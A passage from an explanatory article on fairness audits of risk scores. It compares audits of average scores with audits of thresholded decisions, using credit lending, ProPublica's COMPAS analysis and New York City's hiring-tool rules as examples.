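For the invented lender, the most accurate shared point has a true positive rate of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.10. A threshold of 0.4 already puts group 2 at this point. Group 1's curve runs above it, so the lender must make worse decisions about group 1. It can reach the shared point by approving a random 78% of group 1 applicants with a score of 0.9 and a random 19% of those with a score of 0.5. It needs two probabilities because there are only three possible scores. A group 1 applicant with a 90% chance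 of repaying then has a 22% risk of refusal, while group 2 applicants with a 50% chance of repaying are certain to get a loan.

The two corrections compare as follows.

| Invented lender, threshold 0.4 | Mean gap, repayers | Mean gap, defaulters | True positive rate gap | False positive rate gap | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 83% |
| Scores corrected for GEO | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 83% |
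| Decisions corrected for equalized odds | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 79.5% |

The mean gaps in the last row are for the original scores, which the lender still has on file. The corrected rule returns only yes or no, so there is no new score to audit. For this reason, Wei and colleagues left Hardt and colleagues' method out of the score comparisons in their experiments. If yes were treated as 1 and no as 0, the mean scores would just be the true and false positive rates, which the method has already made equal. If the lender also uses the original scores to set interest rates, the gap of 0.33 still affects what people pay.

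An auditor could instead examine each applicant's probability of approval. For the three scores, the probabilities are 0.78, 0.19 and 0 in group 1, and 1, 1 and 0 in group 2. In both groups they average 0.60 for repayers and 0.10 for defaulters, so they satisfy GEO. However, they predict repayment poorly, and a lender who thresholded them at 0.5 would bring back a gap of 0.12 between the two groups' approval rates among repayers.

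The correction also works only for the cutoffs and probabilities the developer calculated. Suppose the lender runs short of money and stops lending to anyone with a score of 0.5. The true positive rate falls to 0.56 in group 1 and 0.225 in group 2, and the gap of 0.34 is larger than the original gap. To restore equality, the lender must choose a new shared point and recalculate both groups' rules. A change in base rates alone would not disrupt equality if the scores of repayers and of defaulters kept the same distributions.

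Within these limits, if the score is the best possible prediction from the available data, the method achieves the lowest expected cost of any rule that satisfies equalized odds. If the score is slightly worse, the expected cost stays close to that minimum. For example, if no mistake costs more than 1 and each group's error rates at every threshold are within 0.01 of those of the best score, the expected cost is at most 2√2 × 0.01, or about 0.028, above the minimum. The method needs only the scores, groups and outcomes, so a lender can apply it to a proprietary score without knowing how the score works. Unlike FairScoreTransformer, it requires each applicant's group at the time of the decision.

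### Five lending rules for the same credit scores

Hardt and colleagues applied the method to the credit scores described in the first section, for Asian, black, Hispanic and white borrowers. They counted someone as a defaulter if they were at least 90 days late on any account.

Hardt and colleagues compared five rules: the most profitable threshold for each group, one shared threshold, demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. Equal opportunity needs a separate threshold for each group but no lottery, because the groups only have to match on one rate. Equalized odds did need a lottery, which applied to people whose scores fell within certain bands. Many bands would have worked, and Hardt and colleagues chose the ones that required a lottery for the fewest people.

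According to the profit figures in the first section, equalized odds cost the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity. Equalized odds prevents the lender from using the scores' greater accuracy for white borrowers to avoid white defaulters, which equal opportunity still allows. Lending also became more cautious, so good borrowers in every group found it slightly harder to get a loan. Demographic parity reversed the original disparity, making it easier for good black borrowers to get loans than for good borrowers in other groups.

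The incentive to collect better data is also much stronger under equalized odds, because even one small group with poor predictions limits the accuracy of decisions about everyone.

How much the two criteria differ depends partly on which outcome is used. Hardt and colleagues used default on any account rather than on the new loan because the higher default rate made the contrast clearer. A lender concerned with the 2% of new loans that default might find the two criteria closer in cost.

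All five rules use the same scores, so an audit of average scores would find the same gaps under each rule, whether the lender maximized its profit or satisfied equalized odds exactly.

### Penalizing the distance between score distributions

The invented lender's GEO correction removed the mean gap among repayers but only reduced the average absolute threshold gap from 0.33 to 0.22. A developer who does not know which threshold the lender will use has reason to reduce the average absolute threshold gap too. This gap equals the Wasserstein-1 distance between the groups' scores, so the developer can build it into the model's training.

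Medina-Olivares and colleagues do this with findr, a credit model published in August 2026. Its log-odds are the sum of an ordinary linear formula, whose coefficients a lender can read, and a neural network that handles whatever the linear formula misses. Training minimizes

log loss + w · [ W₁ among repayers + W₁ among defaulters ],

where W₁ is the distance between the two groups' score distributions and w is the weight of the penalty. For scores on a line, sorting is enough to calculate the distance exactly, and small changes to the model's parameters change it smoothly almost everywhere. The training algorithm can therefore reduce it in the same way as any other error.

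If the two distances add up to D, the mean gaps for the two outcomes add up to at most D, so a small penalty ensures approximate GEO. It limits the gap at any single threshold less tightly. With D = 0.08, true positive rates could still differ by 0.4 at thresholds spanning a fifth of the scale. Medina-Olivares and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty does not guarantee fairness at every threshold, and evaluate the models by the distance between distributions rather than by error rates at a lender's cutoff.

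The first simulation had 10,000 borrowers, 30% of them in the disadvantaged group. One feature that lowers the risk of default averaged one unit higher in the other group. As w increased, the model's coefficient for this feature shrank towards zero, while the other coefficients changed relatively little. The model lost real information about repayment because that information also differed between the groups. A lender in the earlier wealth example would lose information in the same way.

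They then used eight public credit datasets and compared borrowers aged 25 or under with older ones. The table gives findr's area under the ROC curve on new data, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | People | No penalty | w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 0.850 | 0.849 |
| South German Credit | 1,000 | 0.823 | 0.824 |
| Taiwan Credit Default | 30,000 | 0.774 | 0.774 |
| UK Credit | 30,000 | 0.722 | 0.725 |
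| Vehicle Car Loan | 233,154 | 0.641 | 0.611 |
| MyHome Loan | 7,000 | 0.616 | 0.611 |
| Thomas Loan | 1,225 | 0.597 | 0.600 |
| PAKDD 2010 | 50,000 | 0.587 | 0.587 |

A light penalty barely worsened predictions except on the vehicle loans, but heavier penalties could worsen them considerably. On the Taiwanese data, findr's combined distance fell from about 0.08 without a penalty to nearly zero at w = 2, while its excess log loss rose from about 0.01 to 0.10. At w = 1, the area under the curve had already dropped from 0.774 to 0.665 on the Taiwanese data and from 0.641 to 0.513 on the vehicle loans.

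A plain neural network fell to 0.5 on the vehicle loans at w = 0.1, which is no better than guessing. A model that gives everyone the same score has a distance of zero, so a small distance is an improvement only if the model still predicts well.

Squeezing the scale, as in the earlier relabelling example, also shrinks the distance, and something similar may have happened with the PAKDD data. As the penalty grew, the area under the curve fell while the Brier score improved, and Medina-Olivares and colleagues suggest that the forecasts became less extreme. The rank-based distance described earlier would distinguish a squeezed scale from a real reduction in disparity.

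Small samples make some of the results hard to interpret. The two smallest datasets, South German and Thomas, had among the widest ranges of distances. A test set with 20% of the Thomas borrowers has 245 people, about 19 of them aged 25 or under. If these young borrowers default at the overall rate, only about five of them are defaulters, and the distance among defaulters depends on those five scores. With so few people, chance alone would produce a sizeable distance, regardless of the penalty's effect.

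## When an audit of scores and an audit of decisions disagree

The best-known fairness audit of a risk score is ProPublica's 2016 analysis of COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It was an audit of decisions, although some later work describes it as a finding about average scores. The difference hardly affects the conclusion for COMPAS, because both kinds of audit show a disparity in the same direction. In other cases the two audits can lead to different conclusions, and the data usually contain signs of this.

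### What ProPublica tested

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. The developer, Northpointe (now equivant), labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, and searched public records for new arrests within two years of each score. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts medium and high scores together as higher risk, which puts the threshold between 4 and 5. Its stated reason is that, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones.

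Here, the positive outcome is not being arrested again, and the positive decision is a low rating. The results cover 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants.

| Defendants | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, rated low (true positive rate) | 55.2% | 76.5% | 21 points |
| Reoffended, rated low (false positive rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% | 20 points |
| Did not reoffend, rated low or medium | 84% | 95% | 11 points |

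The first row contains the famous finding in reverse: among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a higher-risk rating. In the last row, the threshold rises to between 7 and 8, so only a high score counts against the defendant.

All of these figures are shares of people on one side of a cutoff, so ProPublica tested thresholded equalized odds. Kleinberg and colleagues nevertheless say the critique concerns violations of their two balance conditions, which compare average scores. ProPublica's figures allow a rough check of one of those conditions. If a low rating counts as 1, medium as 0.5 and high as 0, then among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants average about 0.70 and white defendants about 0.86. The gap of 0.16 is the average of the gaps at the two thresholds. Becker and colleagues' average gaps for the full ten-point score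 are 0.16 and 0.15 for the two outcomes, or roughly one and a half points each.

COMPAS therefore also fails GEO, but by a smaller margin than it fails equalized odds at ProPublica's threshold. The two audits agree because all the gaps disadvantage black defendants, so they don't cancel out.

ProPublica also tested decisions with a logistic regression, which predicts whether a defendant gets a higher-risk rating rather than predicting the score. After adjusting for age, sex, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person reoffended, it found that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk rating. That figure applies only to a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences who faced a felony charge and did not reoffend. The coefficients put his chance of a higher-risk rating at 18% if he is white and 26% if he is black. With ten prior offences,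 the chances would be 76% and 84%, a relative difference of only 10%.

Northpointe's reply, equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias and appeals to different criteria, "accuracy equity" and "predictive parity". Accuracy equity means that the score ranks people about equally well within each race, and predictive parity means that a given rating is about equally reliable for each race. ProPublica's own numbers largely support both claims. Among defendants rated higher-risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Within either race, the score ordered a random pair of defendants correctly about 62% of the time.

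ProPublica answered that the tool looks fair to its customers, mainly judges, but not to the defendants it wrongly classifies as future criminals. Both sides could be right about the numbers, because equal predictive values and equal error rates conflict when base rates differ between groups. More data could not have settled the argument, because the two sides disagreed about which errors matter for fairness.

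### Signs that the verdicts may differ

Six conditions account for most disagreements between the two kinds of audit.

| Condition | Sign in the data | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Different spread among people with the same outcome | Standard deviations differ between groups, or threshold gaps change direction along the scale | Averages match but decisions do not |
| Many people near the threshold | A large share of one outcome class scores within a few hundredths of it | A small mean gap goes with a large threshold gap |
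| Rescaled score | The mean gap grows, shrinks or reverses when recalculated on ranks or log-odds | The verdict on averages changes but decisions stay the same |
| Thresholds that differ by group or change later | No single threshold reproduces the logged decisions | Decision gaps change but the mean gap does not |
| Coarse or tied scores | Many people share one value | Error rates jump when the threshold passes that value |
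| Small groups | Few people in a group have one of the outcomes | The verdicts differ by chance |

Earlier sections gave examples of the first and third conditions. The second is easy to quantify when one group's scores are the other's moved down by a small amount d. The threshold gap is then approximately

d · f(t),

where f(t) is the density of scores at the threshold among people with the outcome in question. Suppose 20% of repayers score within 0.02 of the threshold on either side. The density there is 0.20/0.04 = 5, and a mean gap of 0.02 becomes a threshold gap of about 0.10. If scores were spread evenly over the whole scale, the density would be 1 and the threshold gap would be only 0.02. An auditor should therefore count the people near the threshold before deciding that a mean gap is negligible.

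Separate thresholds can produce the opposite pattern, bringing the groups' error rates closer together while leaving the mean gap as large as before. To detect this, the auditor can look for refused applicants in one group who scored higher than approved applicants in another. Such cases show that the thresholds differed, that a threshold changed between the two decisions, or that someone considered more than the score. The dates of the decisions help distinguish these explanations.

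When scores are tied at the cutoff, error rates can depend on whether the rule approves applicants who score exactly at it. Suppose the invented lender sets its cutoff at 0.5. The gap in true positive rates is 0.495 if the lender approves everyone above the cutoff and 0.32 if it approves everyone at or above it. The gap in mean scores is the same under both rules. The auditor should find out which rule the lender's software applies before calculating error rates.

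### How much of each gap could be chance

Both kinds of gap come with a simple standard error. For a threshold gap between groups a and b, it is

√( p_a(1 − p_a)/n_a + p_b(1 − p_b)/n_b ),

where p is the true or false positive rate. For a mean gap, it is

√( s_a²/n_a + s_b²/n_b ),

where s is the standard deviation of the scores. In both formulas n counts only the people with the outcome in question, because the others contribute nothing to that gap. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

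The gaps in ProPublica's data are far too large to be due to chance. The true positive rates differ by 0.21 (interval 0.18 to 0.25), and the false positive rates differ by 0.20 (interval 0.16 to 0.23).

A large sample can still give an imprecise estimate for one of the two outcomes. ProPublica also examined a separate COMPAS score for violent reoffending. Its data included 2,059 white defendants who did not commit a new violent offence but only 206 who did. The gap in false positive rates was 0.20, give or take 0.02, while the gap in true positive rates was 0.24, give or take 0.08.

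For the same people, the mean gap is usually the more precise of the two measures. The variance of a score between 0 and 1 with mean m is at most m(1 − m), which is the variance of a yes-or-no decision with the same average. The invented lender, with 100 repayers in group 1 and 40 in group 2, shows the difference:

| Outcome | Gap in decisions at a threshold of 0.4 | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers | 0.32 ± 0.16 | 0.33 ± 0.11 |
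| Defaulters | 0.18 ± 0.10 | 0.10 ± 0.05 |

With a quarter as many applicants in the same proportions, the margins of error would double. The interval for the gap in repayers' decisions would then just include zero, while the interval for the gap in their mean scores would not. An auditor might report that the scores are biased and the decisions are not, even though the two estimated gaps are almost the same size. The right conclusion would be that the sample was too small to audit the decisions.

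These formulas are unreliable for very small groups. If all ten repayers in a group get loans, the formula gives that group's rate a standard error of zero. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative for proportions, puts the true rate between 72% and 100%. The formulas also assume that decisions are independent, so an auditor with several decisions about the same person should resample people, keeping each person's decisions together.

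Failing to find a gap also doesn't show that there is none. To show that a gap is within a tolerance of 0.05, an audit should find that the whole confidence interval is within it. If the true positive rate is about 0.8 and the observed gap is exactly zero, that takes about 490 people with outcome 1 in each group. For a gap in mean scores, about 190 are enough if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.25. Many minority groups in real audits are smaller than either number, and the audit should report that it is not known whether their gaps are within the tolerance.

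### Verdicts that move with the threshold

In the COMPAS table, the size of the racial disparity depends on both the threshold and the measure. When only a high score counts against a defendant, rather than a medium or high one, the gap between black and white defendants who did not reoffend falls from 21 points to 11. But the ratio of bad ratings, which ProPublica emphasized, rises. Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated medium or high, and three times as likely to be wrongly rated high. The ratio of good ratings moves closer to parity, from 0.72 to 0.88, so under a four-fifths rule applied to people who did not reoffend, COMPAS would fail at the lower threshold and pass at the higher one. An auditor should therefore avoid changing the threshold and the measure at the same time.

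*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) tested face recognition software that decides whether two photographs show the same person. The software scores the similarity of the two images and accepts them as a match when the score exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rose, the largest gap between groups in false positive rates approached zero, while the largest gap in false negative rates approached one. The gap in accuracy fell from about 0.17 to 0.07. At a high threshold, an auditor who checked only false matches would therefore have approved software that an auditor of missed matches would have rejected.

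Alsayed also combines the measures into a Fairness Disagreement Index, which is 0 when they agree completely. Across the thresholds tested, the index fell only from 1.14 to 1.00 with FaceNet, a face-recognition model, and had values from 1.05 to 0.99 with a second model, ArcFace. Alsayed interprets values above 1 as substantial disagreement at every threshold.

These numbers deserve little weight. The photographs had no demographic labels, so the study grouped people by the first letter of their names. It also reports no confidence intervals. A gap of nearly one in false negative rates would mean that the software missed almost every true match in one range of the alphabet and almost none in another. That is hard to explain except by tiny samples or an error. The paper also describes this gap as low and stable in one of its tables.

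The sample results are arithmetically impossible too. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of accuracy on matching pairs and accuracy on non-matching pairs. The first group has a false positive rate of 0.05 and a false negative rate of 0.03, so its overall accuracy must be between 0.95 and 0.97, but the paper gives 0.90. The other three groups have the same problem.

The index seems to create some of the disagreement it measures. In those sample results, accuracy, false positives and false negatives all rank the four groups in the same order from best to worst. Yet the index comes out at about 0.91, because the printed formula treats high accuracy and a low error rate as opposite rankings. Verdicts do depend on the threshold, but ProPublica's simple comparison of two thresholds is better evidence for this.

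### Similar names in software

Auditors usually get these measures from fairness libraries, where the names are easy to confuse. AIF360 has ordinary true and false positive rates, which count decisions, and generalized ones, which average the scores, as generalized equalized odds requires. Fairlearn's equalized odds difference function takes yes-or-no predictions and by default returns the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. It therefore measures thresholded equalized odds, and someone must choose the threshold before using it.

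An analyst can use a function named for generalized rates without auditing the scores. If the analyst enters yes-or-no predictions, the function returns the ordinary rate.

Libraries and papers also combine the two gaps in different ways. AIF360's average odds difference adds the signed gaps in true and false positive rates and divides by two. A credit-scoring paper by Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), in *The more the merrier*, measures what it calls separation with the formula

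½ | (FPR₁ − FPR₀) + (FNR₁ − FNR₀) |,

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates and the subscripts denote the two groups. Applied to ProPublica's counts at the threshold between 4 and 5, the three measures give very different results.

| Measure | Result for COMPAS |
|---|---|
| Fairlearn's equalized odds difference | 0.21 |
| AIF360's average odds difference, black minus white | −0.21 |
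| Pérez-Peralta and colleagues' formula | 0.01 |

The last result is almost zero because black defendants had a higher false negative rate and a lower false positive rate, and these differences cancel in the formula. A score that penalizes every member of one group tends to produce this pattern. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues describe the measure in words as an average of absolute deviations, which would give 0.21, so the formula may be a misprint. Anyone who used the printed formula in an audit would still find almost no disparity in the field's most famous case of unequal error rates.

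The terms also differ. Their "separation at a threshold" means thresholded equalized odds, not equality of the whole score distributions. They recommend it for credit scoring because it allows for different repayment rates and different costs of error. They also use "equal opportunity" to mean equal false positive rates, whereas Hardt and colleagues use it to mean equal true positive rates. A report that names a criterion should therefore state the formula, the threshold and how the outcome is coded.

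### New York City's hiring rules

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. When the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the rules for the law, it faced a similar choice between scores and decisions, but without any data on outcomes.

DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022) contains the first version. For tools that score candidates, the auditor would calculate each group's impact ratio by dividing its average score by that of the highest-scoring group. In the department's example of "culture fit" scores, Hispanic women average 47 and white men 86, so the women's impact ratio is 0.547.

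This ratio depends on where the scale starts. If the vendor added 100 points to every score, the averages would be 147 and 186 and the ratio would rise to 0.79, although nobody's position had changed. The difference between the averages would still be 39 points.

Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the impact ratio for tools that score candidates compares groups' "scoring rates", the share of each group scoring above the overall median. An earlier version of the rule compared average scores. For tools that select candidates outright, both versions compare selection rates. The adopted rule took effect on July 5, 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

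Switching to a median threshold removed the dependence on the scores' scale, because no increasing transformation can move someone across the median. It also turned an audit of scores into an audit of decisions at a threshold the employer may never use. For example, an employer that interviews the top 5% of applicants learns little from an audit of who is in the top half.

The median also causes problems when scores are tied. If a tool gives 60% of applicants its top rating, the median is the top rating and nobody scores above it. Every group's scoring rate is then zero, and the impact ratio is zero divided by zero.

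Both versions of the impact ratio are forms of demographic parity, so neither accounts for whether the candidates would have done the job well. Requiring audits to include job performance would be difficult, since employers observe it only for the people they hire. But without that data, a low impact ratio cannot show whether the tool treats equally capable candidates differently.

Sampling error is a serious problem in the adopted rule's own example, which covers 168 applicants with known sex and race. Two of its categories contain only four people each. Three of the four men in the Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander category score above the median, which ties for the highest rate at 75%. If the fourth had swapped scores with an Asian man above the median, the highest rate would have been 100%, and white men's impact ratio would have dropped from 0.47 to 0.35 without any change in their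 scores. The rule lets auditors exclude categories with less than 2% of the data, but four people out of 168 are 2.4%.

An audit under Local Law 144 is mainly a disclosure. DCWP's *AEDT FAQ* explains that the law does not require any specific action in response to the results, though other anti-discrimination laws still apply. In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

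### Errors in the recorded outcome

Errors in outcome data can affect any audit that uses outcomes, whether it compares scores or decisions. Some of these errors have surprisingly little effect. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica built its two-year dataset, which left it with too many reoffenders. A correction based on the date of each COMPAS screening lowered the reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changed the predictive values, but it barely changed the false positive and false negative rates.

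Error rates are calculated separately for people with each outcome, so extra reoffenders do not change the share of reoffenders rated low, provided that the extra ones have scores like the others. The same is true of average scores by outcome, so this mistake has little effect on either audit. It weakens Northpointe's argument more, because that argument depends on predictive values.

Putting people in the wrong outcome class is more harmful. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and estimated from a sample of 400 cases that 3.75% of the matches were wrong. For a worst-case estimate, suppose that the error rate was the same for both races, that every wrong match produced the wrong outcome, and that all these errors exaggerated the gap among people who did not reoffend. About 139 black and 92 white defendants would need reclassifying. After that correction,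 40% of black and 28% of white non-reoffenders would be rated higher risk, leaving a gap of 12 points.

Errors that differ between groups can create a gap from nothing. Let η_a be the share of people in group a recorded with outcome 1 whose true outcome was 0. If these people have scores typical of their true outcome, the group's recorded average is

(1 − η_a) · m₁ + η_a · m₀,

where m₁ and m₀ are the true average scores for the two outcomes. If the true averages are the same in groups a and b, the recorded averages still differ by (η_b − η_a)(m₁ − m₀). The same formula applies to decisions, with the true and false positive rates in place of m₁ and m₀.

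The earlier model that satisfied separation had average scores of 0.70 for repayers and 0.30 for defaulters. At a threshold of 0.4, its true and false positive rates were 0.90 and 0.40. If the lender failed to record some defaults, 10% of the recorded repayers in group 1 and 30% of those in group 2 might actually have defaulted. An audit would then find gaps between the groups of 0.08 in recorded repayers' average score and 0.10 in true positive rate, even though the model treats both groups the same among people with the same true outcome. Errors in the other direction could hide a real disparity of the same size.

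In this example, the two audits would agree and both would be wrong, so their agreement doesn't show that the outcome data are accurate. The auditor needs outside evidence, such as a second source of records or a sample of cases checked by hand, to estimate the error rate in the data separately for each group. This evidence is hardest to get for rearrest, because no record shows which offences the police missed.

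### Matching the criterion to the use

When a score sets a price, the average matters, and it is best to average the price itself. If a lender cuts the interest rate by 0.1 percentage points for each extra 0.01 of score, a gap of 0.05 in mean score among repayers costs the lower-scoring group an average of half a percentage point, or $50 a year on a $10,000 loan. If the lender uses price bands, the auditor should convert each score into its price before averaging, because GEO on the original scores would only approximate the price gap.

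An audit of prices leaves out the people who were refused loans. With a threshold of 0.7, every applicant the hypothetical lender approves has a score of 0.9 and pays the same rate, so prices don't differ between the groups. But 72% of repayers in group 1 get loans, compared with 22.5% in group 2. A lender that decides both whom to approve and what rate to charge needs an audit of each decision.

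Kleinberg and colleagues point out that risk scores often inform a person's decision. A judge may read a 7 very differently from a 5, or may notice only that both are labeled "medium". Among people with the same outcome, the auditor should compare the share of each group that receives each value or label the judge sees. If those shares match, no rule based on the score alone can produce unequal error rates. Calibration within groups matters too, because the judge will read the number as an estimate of the defendant's risk. Matching shares and calibration usually conflict when base rates differ, so the court has to decide which disparity it can tolerate.

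Neither audit of the score can replace an audit of what judges do with it. A judge might follow the score for one group and override it for another, and only the judge's orders would show this. Local Law 144 leaves a similar gap. DCWP's rule covers a hiring score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A score given the same weight as the interview falls outside the rule, even if it decides many close cases.

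When a score is used with a fixed threshold, thresholded equalized odds at that threshold is the natural criterion because it measures what happens to people. The mean gap is secondary, useful mainly as a warning about what might happen if the threshold changes. If the organization expects to use several thresholds, the auditor should test each of them. A developer whose customers set their own thresholds should report the gaps at thresholds across the whole scale.

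### A short audit procedure

1. Write down how the organization uses the score, including every threshold, price band or label, the rule for ties and the dates of any changes.
2. Find out who records the outcome, whose outcomes are missing and how often the records are wrong in each group.
3. Count the people in each group with each outcome, and choose the measure and the tolerance before calculating any gaps.
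4. Calculate the mean gap for each outcome with its interval, on the scale in use and again on ranks.
5. Calculate the gaps in true and false positive rates from the decisions the organization actually made, also with intervals. Repeat the calculation by applying the official threshold to the scores, and investigate any difference.
6. Plot the signed gap at every threshold for each outcome, and mark the thresholds in use.
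7. If the two verdicts differ, check the six conditions in the table above. Base the main verdict on the measure that matches the use, and publish the other one beside it.
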